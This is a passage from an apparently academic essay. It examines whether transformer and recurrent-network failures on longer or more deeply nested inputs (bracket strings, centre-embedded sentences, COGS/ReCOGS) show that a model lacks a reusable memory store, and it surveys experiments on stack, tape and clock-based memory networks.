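Morten Christiansen made this kind of complaint about linguistics in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (1994). He argued that linguists should abandon the distinction between competence and performance, which they used to protect unlimited grammars from the evidence of human failure. He also disputed the pencil-and-paper evidence, arguing that people who get better at nested sentences after training are using general reasoning rather than revealing a hidden unlimited competence. The simple recurrent networks he trained broke down with increasing depth in much the way people do.

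Ziv and colleagues accept the distinction for people but not for current language models. They see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how these models handle nested sentences, so they see no need to posit a hidden competence. This looks too strong as a general claim about language models, because extra computation turns wrong answers into right ones on some tasks. The glow-stick example shows this, and Millière and Rathkopf cite similar results for mathematics and science problems. But none of these problems depends on deep nesting, so they don't refute the narrower claim about nested sentences.

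The critic complains that believers in symbolic memory can explain away every failure. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues warn that explanations of success without symbols are also unfalsifiable in practice, because a sceptic can always propose another association that the model might have picked up.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably proposes that an excuse for a failure should be plausible and should explain the failure better than the absence of the ability does. Fodor and Pylyshyn's pencil and paper example suggests applying this standard by changing the resource, leaving the knowledge alone, and seeing whether performance recovers. An excuse can be tested this way if it specifies in advance which change will help, but not if it is offered only after each new failure. The test is hard to run on transformers because changing the number of layers or the positional encoding usually means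 retraining, and the retrained model may have learned something that the original never did.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Premise 3 says that nothing else explains the failure, which is more than anyone can show. A weaker version asks how likely the failure would have been if the model did have a store. Bayes' rule says how much difference that makes. Writing F for the failure:

$$\frac{P(\text{no store}\mid F)}{P(\text{store}\mid F)}=\frac{P(\text{no store})}{P(\text{store})}\times\frac{P(F\mid\text{no store})}{P(F\mid\text{store})}$$

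The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The example starts with even odds that the model has a store, and assumes that a model without one would fail the test with probability 0.95. Such a model might occasionally pass because a heuristic happens to work on the test inputs. If a model with a store would also fail with probability 0.6, because of unfamiliar positions or too few layers, the ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, and the probability of "no store" rises from 0.50 to only 0.61. If a better experiment removes most of those other causes, so that a model with a store would fail with probability 0.1, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 0.90.

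| Chance of failure with a store (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no store after a failure | Probability of a store after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The top row represents someone who excuses every failure. If they expect a model with a store to fail as often as a model without one, they learn nothing from a failure, but they can't count a success as evidence for a store either. In the middle row, a success is far more informative than a failure because it is 8 times as likely with a store as without one (0.4/0.05). A researcher whose test contains many other obstacles should therefore give a lot of weight to a pass and little to a failure.

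Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help. Two independent failures in the middle row would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and raise the probability of "no store" to 0.71. But failures at lengths 50, 60 and 70 may all come from the same trouble with unfamiliar positions, in which case the later ones add almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Three conclusions

The phrase "no such store" in step 4 can mean at least three things.

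The mildest conclusion is that the model has no unbounded memory. This is true, as it is of every physical computer. It still matters to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted a memory that could expand without limit, at least in principle.

A more interesting conclusion is that the model uses no store on this task. Failure can support this conclusion if the experiment has controlled for limited capacity and the other possible causes. Causal interventions on inputs within the training range can test it more directly. Even if the conclusion is correct, the model may use a store on other tasks.

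The conclusion that the model has no store at all is the hardest to justify. For a small transformer that has only ever seen brackets, it's close to the previous conclusion, because there is little else for a store to do. But a large language model handles thousands of tasks, and failing at one shows little about the others. Extending the conclusion to transformers in general is riskier still. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 tokens, and it was almost perfect at 100, whereas transformers trained from scratch on addition typically generalize to longer problems barely or not at all. The counting result shows that the architecture doesn't make failure beyond the training length inevitable, but it doesn't demonstrate a store, because counting needs much less memory than matching brackets.

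Showing that a model uses a heuristic is not enough to establish any of the three conclusions. BERT, an older language model, often judged one sentence to follow from another because the two shared words, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses whether it might have represented that rule internally. A heuristic can also use memory. For example, a model might close every bracket with the type of the most recent opener, whether or not that opener is already closed. On strings of depth 1, such as `()[]`, it is always right. On `([])` it gets the first closer right and the second wrong, so if it was trained only on depth 1, it fails as soon as the depth increases. Yet it marks each opener's type and fetches the latest one by the same operation every time. It has a store but lacks the rule for skipping brackets that are already closed.

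## How systems with a known memory handle longer and deeper inputs

According to Premise 1, a reusable store works the same way at any length or depth within its capacity. We can check this directly in networks built with a stack or a tape. If those networks also fail on longer or deeper inputs, a failure is weaker evidence that another model lacks a store. People are a less direct test because nobody can inspect their memory for sentences, but much of the debate started with them.

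### People and nested sentences

A centre embedding places one clause inside another, between a subject and its verb. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", readers have to remember that "keys" is plural until they reach "are", and match "man" with "holds" before then.

People seldom produce such sentences. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) cites a 2007 study by the linguist Fred Karlsson as finding that they are rare in writing, especially with several levels, and almost absent from speech. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) cites the same study for a typical limit of two levels. Rarity alone doesn't show that people can't understand deeper sentences, since speakers may prefer other ways of saying the same thing.

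*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which Italian speakers had to spot verbs that didn't agree with their subjects. They did better than chance even when both the inner and outer subjects were some distance from their verbs. But they made more mistakes on the inner pair, even though the outer pair is further apart.

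A stack would behave differently. When "holds" arrives, "man" is the most recent unfinished item, so a stack would return it first. A full stack that dropped its oldest item would lose "keys" and keep "man". The human errors look more like those of a memory that is already occupied when the second item arrives.

The same paper describes a recurrent network with this problem. Earlier work on an English language model found two units, out of 1,300, that carried a subject's grammatical number across a long gap, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Removing either unit pushed the model's long-distance agreement towards chance. Other units recorded only the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues predicted that once the outer subject had occupied the long-range units, the model would have nowhere to keep the inner subject's number. They found similar units in an Italian model,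 which handled the outer subject-verb pair but fell below chance on the inner pair. The model therefore had a working memory for number that failed at the second item because it had room for only one.

### The dispute over comparing people with language models

In 2021 Lakretz and colleagues gave a similar test to four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's early transformer language model. The largest was nearly perfect on short inner pairs, as in "The keys that the man holds are". With a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" added after "man", all four fell below chance on the inner pair in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, but stayed above chance on the outer pair. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers share recurrent networks' weakness in recursive processing. A later version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions,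 Like Humans?*, extended the test to eight models.

Lampinen objected that only the people had practised for the test, with 40 trials, and tested Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Without examples, it too did worse than chance in two conditions. With two correct sentences in the prompt, both of the easier short kind, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight sentences, its error rate was below 10% in every condition.

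Lampinen then tested the model on longer and more deeply nested sentences. Adding two more phrases between the inner subject and its verb raised the error rate modestly, to less than 20%. Adding another level of nesting raised it much more, although the model still made fewer errors than people had made on the shallower version. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people performed near chance when they first saw the hardest sentences, even after their practice trials.

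The comparison is still imperfect. The people read Italian and could respond at any time up to the end of the sentence, while the model read English and had to choose at the verb. Lampinen also notes that smaller models such as GPT-2 might gain less from examples. But the general conclusion of 2021 no longer holds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, takes the results to suggest that transformers given a few examples can handle such nesting as well as people can.

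For premise 1, the human evidence shows that how well people handle nested sentences can depend heavily on practice as well as memory. It can't show how a stack behaves, because nobody knows whether people use one.

### Networks with a stack or a tape

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested networks whose external memory they had built themselves. Each controller was a recurrent network that read one symbol at a time and operated the memory, which was a stack in one design and a tape in the other. Each memory cell held eight numbers.

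The stack network doesn't choose outright between pushing, popping and doing nothing. It gives each operation a weight, and the weights add up to one. The new stack is a mixture of the three results. For a cell i below the top, with cells numbered downwards:

$$s_t[i]=a_{\text{push}}\,s_{t-1}[i-1]+a_{\text{pop}}\,s_{t-1}[i+1]+a_{\text{none}}\,s_{t-1}[i]$$

A push moves each item down a cell and puts a new one on top, and a pop moves each item up. The network mixes the results of its stack operations according to the weight it gives each one. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the result is an ordinary stack. Otherwise, neighbouring items are blended together. Engineers use such mixtures because the usual training method needs operations that can be adjusted in small steps.

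A small blur in each push can badly corrupt a stack over a long input. Suppose that every push has a weight of 0.99 and doing nothing has a weight of 0.01. After 40 further pushes, about 67% of an item is in the correct cell, but after 500, less than 1% is. With a push weight of 0.9999, 95% would still be there after 500 pushes. Both networks have a stack, but the first network's is of little use at that length because its pushes are less sharp.

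The tape network can write to its current cell and then stay there or move one cell left or right. It can also jump in either direction by the length of the input. These operations have weights too. The network can return to the start of a stored string and read forwards, so it can repeat the string in its original order, whereas a stack returns it in reverse.

Delétang and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They enlarged the memory for the longer tests so that it wouldn't run out. The controller received only the contents of the current memory cell, so the extra cells didn't change its input. They counted a task as solved if the best trained network averaged at least 90% of output symbols correct.

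| Network | Tasks solved by the best run | Tasks with an average of at least 90% across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Tape | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Seven of the stack network's eight failures are not straightforward evidence against premise 1, because tasks such as repeating a string, binary addition and multiplication need more than a single stack. The tape network similarly failed at binary multiplication, which takes more steps than the network had. The stack network's eighth failure was on solving an arithmetic equation with an unknown, for which a stack should be enough.

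The second column is stronger evidence against the premise. On a task that required a series of pushes and pops, the best tape network scored 100%, but the average for tape networks was 66.9%. All of these networks had a tape with plenty of room, but they differed in whether they had learned to use it well.

The length of the training strings also mattered. Stack networks trained only on strings shorter than 10 symbols failed to reverse longer ones. Delétang and colleagues suggest that these networks had in effect memorized a lookup table, despite having a stack. On another task, deciding whether a string contained an even number of a given symbol, the networks succeeded without ever pushing anything onto the stack. A network can therefore leave its built-in memory unused whether it fails or succeeds at a task.

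When reversal did work, the operation weights showed that the network, as expected, pushed every symbol until the input ended, then popped until the stack was empty. Some successful networks still lost a little accuracy as strings got longer, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to small numerical errors building up.

### Pushdown Layers

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Pushdown Layers*, added a stack to a transformer. Their model keeps a "stack tape" that stores a number for how deeply each token is nested in phrases. After "The dog is", the tape is 1, 1, 0, because "The dog" is a phrase and "is" doesn't yet belong to one. When "happy" arrives, the model joins it to "is" and joins the result to "The dog", so the tape becomes 2, 2, 2, 2.

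A learned part of the model selects which earlier phrase the new token should join, and an ordinary stack algorithm then updates the tape. The model reads the tape by turning each depth into a learned vector and adding it to that token's key before computing attention. This can shift attention away from closed phrases, but it doesn't force the model to attend to any particular token.

Murty and colleagues trained six-layer models on 100,000 strings of Dyck-(20,10), with and without the stack tape. Both versions also learned to predict which brackets belonged together, so this extra training can't explain the difference between them. The accuracies below are for choosing the correct closing bracket:

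| Test | Without stack tape | With stack tape |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bracket 50 tokens away | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| 100 tokens away | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| 200 tokens away | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| 300 tokens away | 14.1% | 42.9% |
| Nesting 15 to 50 deep | 40.6% | 68.3% |

The stack tape added nearly 28 points on deeper strings and about 29 at a distance of 300. Yet at that distance, the model with the tape still chose the wrong bracket more than half the time. Limited capacity is a poor explanation for these errors, since the tape gains a new entry with every token.

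The design suggests several other possible causes. When the model builds the tape itself, one wrong decision about a phrase gives later reads the wrong depths. Deep strings may also need depth vectors that were seldom or never used in training. And the vectors already computed for earlier tokens don't change when the tape does, so they can reflect outdated depths. The accuracy figures don't separate these causes, but in every case the model can retrieve the stored information only through attention. A model with an explicit stack and a soft read can therefore show the same kind of failure that people cite as evidence that a model has no stack.

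### Memory of a fixed size

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal prove in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) that a simple recurrent network can also simulate a stack inside its own state if its numbers have unlimited precision. In a decimal illustration, the digits 1 and 2 stand for two bracket types, so 0.12 is a stack with a 1 on top of a 2. Pushing another 2 gives 0.212, and popping removes the first digit after the point. If the network can keep only ten digits, an eleventh push loses the oldest item. The precision needed therefore grows with the depth of nesting, but not with the length of the input at a given depth.

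Bhattamishra and colleagues found a similar difference in trained LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network Lakretz and colleagues had studied. The training strings had up to 50 tokens and two bracket types. On strings of 52 to 100 tokens, the networks got every prediction right in 75.1% of strings when nesting depth was unrestricted, and in 99.6% when training and testing both kept depth to 10 or less. In a separate test beyond the trained depth, accuracy declined gradually. The gradual decline is consistent with a stack with limited precision, though Bhattamishra and colleagues say the exact mechanism in the trained networks is unclear.

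*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) tests a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory on inputs much longer than those it was trained on. The model carries a set of vectors from one token to the next and updates them five times per token, using the same weights. After training on Dyck-(30,5) strings of up to 40 tokens, it kept about 80% token accuracy at 100,000 tokens, where chance is about 50%. Depth never exceeded 5, so the model never had to store more than five open brackets, and its remaining errors can't come from having too many to store. The experiment doesn't test generalization to deeper nesting.

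Reusing the same update seems to help. In a maze task, the model reached 61% accuracy on larger mazes with five repeated updates, but 51% with five separate layers and 45% with ten. On the bracket task, researchers could read the open brackets more accurately from the model's state than from comparison models' states. This result makes a stack-like memory plausible, but doesn't test whether the model uses that information to produce its answers.

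### Exact and blurred reads

The clearest test of the read operation comes from He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. Their model draws on theories of how the brain represents space. It has three "clocks", each of which can step forwards or backwards and returns to its starting value after a full cycle. At every moment the model stores a record along with the clock readings. To retrieve a record, it finds the latest earlier moment at which a clock showed the reading it shows now:

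$$s=\max\{\,s'<t : g_{s'}=g_t\,\}$$

Here $g_t$ is the clock's reading at moment t. To reverse "abc", the clock could count 1, 2, 3 as the letters arrive and then 3, 2, 1, so that the model would retrieve "c", "b" and "a". A stack works the same way, with the clock stepping forwards for a push and back for a pop. This is close to the repeated retrieval described earlier, in which the model looks for the latest opener at the current depth.

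The learned controller receives only the records that the memory returns, never the clock readings, so a longer input doesn't expose it to unfamiliar numbers. He and Wu trained on lengths 1 to 40 of the 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues had used, and tested on lengths up to 500. Of the 30 runs that learned their training lengths, 27 extrapolated, with an average score of at least 99%. The model solved nine tasks, including reversal, repetition and binary addition. On five others, including arithmetic with nested brackets, no run learned the training lengths.

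He and Wu then retrained models on five tasks with blurred clocks, so that each read averaged the records from nearby readings. Every run still learned its training lengths. But at length 500, accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the four tasks that needed the stored records, while it stayed perfect on the task that didn't need them. The memory had the same size and organization in both experiments, so the blur is the best explanation for the difference.

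The design also makes it possible to change capacity without changing what the model has learned, much like giving someone a pencil and paper. Each clock combines rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps, and takes 2×3×5×7×11=2,310 steps to repeat. He and Wu exchanged the rings after training. With a total cycle of L steps, their theory predicts the following accuracy for reversing a random string of n bits, when n is greater than L:

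$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{L+\frac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}$$

The first L answers are right. For the rest, the model retrieves the wrong record, but the answer is still correct by chance half the time. For L=60 and n=120, the predicted accuracy is therefore 75%. The measured accuracies were within 0.27 percentage points of the predictions on average. With larger rings, models trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a million symbols without error. Someone who had seen only the small-ring results might have concluded that the model had a heuristic for short strings.

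A model with an exact memory can still learn the wrong rule. When He and Wu also gave the controller a running count of its steps, models learning simple arithmetic came to depend on the count, and their accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. Models learning reversal didn't use the count and stayed exact.

### How often a store fails anyway

Systems with a store fail at different rates. The best tape networks solved 11 tasks, but the average network fell short of the same standard on five of them. He and Wu's models with exact reads learned their training lengths in 30 runs, and only 3 of those runs failed on longer inputs. That count includes some tasks that need no stored records. It leaves out runs that never learned the training lengths, which is appropriate here because the argument from failure concerns models that already work within their training range.

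Three failures in 30 match the row of the earlier calculation where a failure is strong evidence that a system has no store. With blurred reads, accuracy collapsed on every memory task, which is closer to the row where a failure is no evidence.

So premise 1 is reasonable for a store that returns one exact item, uses addresses that still work on longer inputs, and has a controller whose rule doesn't depend on input length, but it is not reasonable for every store. A transformer's reads are nearly exact only when one attention score is much higher than the rest, and that gap is not guaranteed to persist on inputs longer or deeper than those in training.

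## What transformers do beyond their training lengths and depths

Experimenters have recorded transformers failing on longer and deeper inputs since at least 2020. Many of their tests increased length and depth together, which makes it hard to tell from the scores what went wrong.

### Early results

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues gave language models short programs that repeatedly changed a few true-or-false variables, and asked for the final value of one of them. They fine-tuned four existing models, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on programs of 3 to 8 operations and tested them on programs of up to 19. All four were nearly perfect within the training range and got rapidly worse beyond it, so greater size didn't help.

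Other models were trained on the same programs with the lines in random order, which makes it impossible to find the answer by running the program. On longer programs, these models did about as well as the ones trained with the lines in the right order. This suggests that little of what the models trained on ordered lines had learned about running a program carried over to longer programs.

A year later, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found a similar collapse on tasks such as multi-digit multiplication. They argued that models get answers right by piecing together fragments of calculations seen in training.

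*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) reconstructs the procedure that a transformer had learned for adding one to a binary number. The experimenters changed individual tokens and watched how the output responded. Their reconstruction predicted 91% of the model's failures. A reconstruction that always predicted failure would score 100% on this measure, so the result is impressive only if the reconstruction also gets the successes right. The learned procedure also seemed to vary with the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, so the task and architecture alone don't determine what a transformer will learn.

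A later study, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), examined models that list a tree's items in a set order. It found that the models' solutions were specific to each depth, which would not meet the condition that a symbolic store reuses one operation everywhere.

### Bracket strings of up to 256 pairs

Altabaa and colleagues ran two experiments on most of their tasks. In one, they trained and tested a four-layer transformer at a single size. In the other, the search over 135 models described earlier, they trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. For brackets, size means the number of pairs, so the longest test strings have 512 brackets.

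| Task | Training and testing at the same size | Training at 8 to 32, testing up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, depth at most 4 | Success at every size | Failure |
| Two bracket types, depth at most 4 | Success at every size | Failure |
| One bracket type, any depth | Success up to 64 | Success in 1 of 27 configurations |
| Two bracket types, any depth | Success up to 64 | Failure |
| One lookup | Success at 256 | Success in 5 of 27 configurations |
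| Two lookups | Success only at 8 | Failure |
| Three lookups | Failure | Failure |

A configuration is one combination of model size and encoding, and it succeeds if any of its five runs does. The lookup tasks are close to following pointers. Each lookup finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol just after that occurrence. In `c a b d a`, a lookup from the last `a` finds the earlier `a` and moves to `b`.

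The first two rows show that a four-layer transformer can handle 512 brackets at depth 4 if it trains on strings of that length. The models that trained on at most 32 pairs must have learned something narrower, although the scoring may make the failure look worse than it was. The model has to give the complete set of tokens that may come next after the start marker and after every bracket. A 256-pair string requires 513 such predictions, and one mistake makes the whole string count as wrong.

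At depth 4 the correct set also contains no opening brackets. A model that lost track of the depth limit would therefore fail even if it always chose the right closing bracket.

Yao and colleagues, who scored only closing brackets, got a better result on longer strings of bounded depth. One version of their transformer, which received each token's position as a single number (the position divided by 6,000), stayed nearly perfect at up to twice the training length. Two versions with other position encodings failed. These results don't contradict those of Altabaa and colleagues, who didn't try the successful encoding and tested at eight times the training length.

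The success with one bracket type at any depth came from one of 135 runs. The model had no positional encoding, only an added start token. A counter is enough to handle one bracket type, so this run isn't evidence that the model used a stack. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) had already reported that very small transformers without positional encodings generalized well on several languages that need only counters.

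The same search failed on one bracket type with a depth limit of 4, although that task looks easier. Averaging may be the reason. If an attention head scores each opener as 1 and each closer as −1, and averages over all the tokens so far, the average at depth 0 is 0 at any length. At depth 4 it is 0.2 after 20 tokens but only 0.02 after 200. A model that has to recognize depth 4 therefore needs a threshold that changes with length, while a model that only has to recognize depth 0 can use a fixed one.

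The other four runs with the same model size and encoding failed. The architecture allowed a general solution, but training seldom produced one. Someone who had seen only the four failed runs might have wrongly concluded that this kind of transformer can't count brackets beyond its training range.

The failures with two and three lookups are weak evidence about memory, because the transformers in the first experiment mostly couldn't learn these tasks at any size. The results with one lookup are more informative, since five configurations could still do it on sequences eight times longer than those in training. Fetching an item by its content can therefore generalize well to longer sequences, at least when the task needs only one lookup.

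No single position encoding was best on every task. Encodings based on the distance between tokens worked for the single lookup, and adding a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector worked for fetching an item by its position. Only a model without position encoding worked on strings with one type of bracket nested to any depth. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already found that removing the encoding helped on bracket strings, as did randomly shifting the positions during training. It concluded that positions unseen in training were a major cause of failure.

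Positional encodings can't be the only cause of failures on longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested whether a seven-layer transformer with no positional encoding could track a series of swaps between slots. With 11 to 19 swaps, just beyond its training range, it got every slot right only 28.1% of the time. With 20 to 40 swaps, it never did. A model that applied one layer repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, scored 90.6% and 4.6% on the same tests.

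### Pretrained language models

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt explained the task and showed three solved examples of size 12. With written reasoning switched off, none of the models solved any of the bracket tasks at 128 pairs.

Pretrained models got worse at fetching an item by its position as the list grew. Small four-layer transformers learned that task at every size, so the pretrained models' failure doesn't reflect a limit of the architecture. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods and tokenization may matter.

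With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128. It still failed on brackets, and the experimenters think the answer format is probably why. For 128 pairs, the model has to write 257 lists of permitted tokens in the right order, one for the empty string and one after each bracket. A model could match brackets well and still fail because it lost its place in the answer. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5 can track nesting, and weaker evidence about models released since.

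### Separating length from depth

Because deep strings can't be short, tests of depth easily become tests of length as well. Randomly sampled strings also tend to get deeper as they get longer. In the experiments above, strings with no depth limit are typically about 2.8 times deeper at 256 pairs than at 32.

A two-by-two design separates the effects. Suppose that training uses strings of 64 brackets, nested at most 4 deep. The experimenter then needs four sets of new test strings:

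| | Depth at most 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 brackets | Neither changes | Only depth changes |
| 256 brackets | Only length changes | Both change |

The top left cell shows whether the model learned the task. The drop in accuracy from that cell to the one on its right measures the effect of depth, and the drop to the one below measures the effect of length. The bottom right cell shows whether length and depth make each other worse. If length alone lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and depth alone by 20, but together they lower it by 60, the model has a problem with the combination that neither separate test would reveal.

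The design works only if the training strings are long enough. A string of depth 8 needs at least 16 brackets, so a model trained on strings of 10 brackets could not be tested in the top right cell.

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* has this problem. It trains a small GPT-2 model to evaluate true-or-false expressions with at most five operators (AND, OR and NOT). An expression nested six deep needs at least six operators, so none of its deeper tests could keep to the training length. These are some of the accuracies, where guessing would give about 50%:

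| Depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 8 operators | 10 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 56% | 62% |
| 6 | Impossible | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| 7 | Impossible | Impossible | 53% | 51% |

The paper concludes that depth is a far greater challenge than length, because accuracy has an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and only −0.21 with length. Depth clearly matters in these results, but length does too. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, and at depth 4, which was within the training range, accuracy fell by 34 points between five operators and eight. The paper's correlations also leave out the results for five operators, where the model was still nearly perfect. Including them would change the correlation with length at depth 4 from −0.31 to about −0.60.

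In the programs described above, nearly every operation extended the chain leading to the answer, so longer programs also had longer chains. Anil and colleagues then came closer to separating the two by training a model on more varied programs, where many lines didn't affect the answer. The model did well on programs with 20 operations, more than any in training, as long as the chain was no longer than those it had trained on. Program length made little difference to accuracy, which depended on the length of the chain.

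The nested plans in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* fill the cell where only depth changes. Every plan has 194 tokens and 48 subgoals of eight types. The experimenters trained 120 models, with 2 to 12 layers and two kinds of positional encoding, and recorded the greatest depth at which each one solved at least half of the plans. The results below are for the 114 models whose configurations reliably learned their training depths:

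| Greatest depth in training | Greatest depth solved at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 |
| 6 | 6 to 9 |
| 8 | 9 to 12 |

A plan counts as solved only if all 48 closers are right, so a model needs about 98.6% accuracy per closer to solve half the plans. Length can't explain these limits, and they didn't vary systematically with the number of layers, the width of the model or the encoding. They varied with the training data, and this is consistent with either a set of heuristics or a stack of limited size.

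The bottom row is evidence against the simplest kind of heuristic, a lookup table of the stacks seen in training. Such a table would have no entry for a stack nine deep, but the models trained to depth 8 all reached at least 9, and some reached 12. Part of what they learned must therefore apply beyond the cases they saw.

The same paper tests chains of reference in 11 pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt lists short functions, each of which calls another and adds a small number. Comment lines pad every prompt to the same length, however long the chain. The models had to give the value of the first function without writing out any steps. They scored 88% to 100% with one function, at most 52% with four, and at most 15% with eight.

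Writing out the order of the calls in the prompt changed accuracy by at most 9 points on average, which suggests that finding the next function wasn't the main difficulty. When a separate program split each chain so that the model evaluated one function at a time, eight of the models now scored 43% to 99% on chains of eight functions. Those models could perform the individual steps reasonably well, but couldn't combine eight of them in a single answer.

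### COGS and ReCOGS

COGS, a benchmark that Kim and Linzen published in 2020, shows how a problem with length can look like a failure of recursion. Models must translate English sentences into logical notation. For "Mia ate a cake", part of the answer is `eat.theme(x_1,x_3)`, which means that `x_3` is the thing eaten. The numbers are word positions, counting from 0, so the cake is `x_3`.

*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists results for nine systems trained on sentences with up to two levels of nesting, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", and tested on sentences with 3 to 12 levels. Seven scored 0%, and the best scored 25%. One possible explanation is that the models can't handle recursion.

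But each extra clause also makes the sentence longer, which introduces positions and variable numbers that never appeared in training. If the highest number in training is 47, the model's vector for the token 48 is still random. COGS marks an answer as wrong unless it matches the expected text exactly, so a model that handled the nesting correctly would still fail if it couldn't write 48.

Wu, Manning and Potts tested this explanation by joining existing training examples end to end and renumbering the variables. This gave the models longer sentences and higher variable numbers without deeper nesting. Both transformers and LSTMs then scored far above the best published results on deeply nested sentences. The change supplied the missing positions and variable numbers together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

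However, this success doesn't show that the models have a stack. In these sentences, each new clause comes at the end of the previous one. Once "Emma said that" begins, no more of the clause about Noah follows, so the model never has to return to it and can just link each verb to the next clause. The sentence about the keys and the man near the cabinet is harder in this respect because its outer verb comes after the inner clause.

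The numbering caused another misleading failure. In the training data, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only the object, so they come late in the sentence and have high numbers. The test puts them in the subject, near the start, and transformers scored 0% on it. When Wu, Manning and Potts moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences with such phrases, the score rose to 18.6%. This change kept the meanings the same but showed the models these phrases with low numbers.

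The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones. "Mia ate a cake" might become `Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6,3) AND theme(6,21)`. The model can use any numbers as long as it uses them consistently. ReCOGS also includes the joined training examples.

Models made some progress on every part of ReCOGS, but it remained hard for them. They did much better on a version that kept the position numbers, which suggests that those numbers had been helping them as well as hurting them. A model can work out a position number from the word's place in the sentence. With random numbers, it has to keep track of which number it gave to which thing, so ReCOGS is a better test of reusable variables.

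### Errors that point to a heuristic

A model's errors can suggest that it learned a heuristic, for example when its answers follow some surface feature of the input. Anil and colleagues found a clear case with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a model on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones, then tested it on 30-bit strings with 1 to 30 ones. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and, on average, no better than chance outside it.

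The model's errors depended on which digit was more common. It tended to answer 0, meaning even, when a string consisted mostly of 0s, and 1, meaning odd, when it consisted mostly of 1s. On a string of mostly 0s, it would therefore tend to be wrong if there were three 1s and right if there were four. Accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% as the number of 1s changed, and the average of about 50% hid this.

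Limited memory can't explain this result. Someone reading the string from left to right only has to remember whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, which takes one bit whether there are three 1s or fifteen. Unfamiliar positions can't explain it either, because the length of the strings never changed.

Another sign is failure on short inputs of a kind that was rare or missing in training. The small transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* trained on expressions with at most one level of brackets. It scored 100% on expressions of 1,000 tokens without nesting but 0% on `((id))`, which has five tokens, so length doesn't explain the failure. The model might have a stack with room for only one bracket, but that would be hard to distinguish from a rule that works only for single brackets.

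A moderate score can also come from a simple rule rather than partial understanding. When Altabaa and colleagues trained models on strings of 128 or more pairs of one bracket type, nested to any depth, the unsuccessful models got 20% to 33% of strings completely right. In about 25% of such strings, the first bracket stays open until the end, so a model that always assumes some bracket is still open will get all of those strings right without counting.

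A model that has learned the right rule but can't find the right item makes different errors. Anil and colleagues saw this when they trained models to solve parity by writing down the running answer after each bit. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which were no different from steps they had practised. The researchers then trained new models with every token masked except the next bit and the previous running answer. These models, which didn't have to search for their inputs, generalized perfectly to longer strings, so the original mistakes look like access failures rather than failures to learn the rule.

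## Failures caused by layer count, attention spread and stopping

A model could hold a correct record of every open bracket and still give a wrong answer. It might have too few layers to compute the answer, its attention might spread over too many tokens to pick out the right one, or it might end its output too early or too late. Whether such a failure is evidence that the model lacks a reusable store depends on what the model could do with more layers, sharper attention or a correct stopping point.

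### Matching brackets one level at a time

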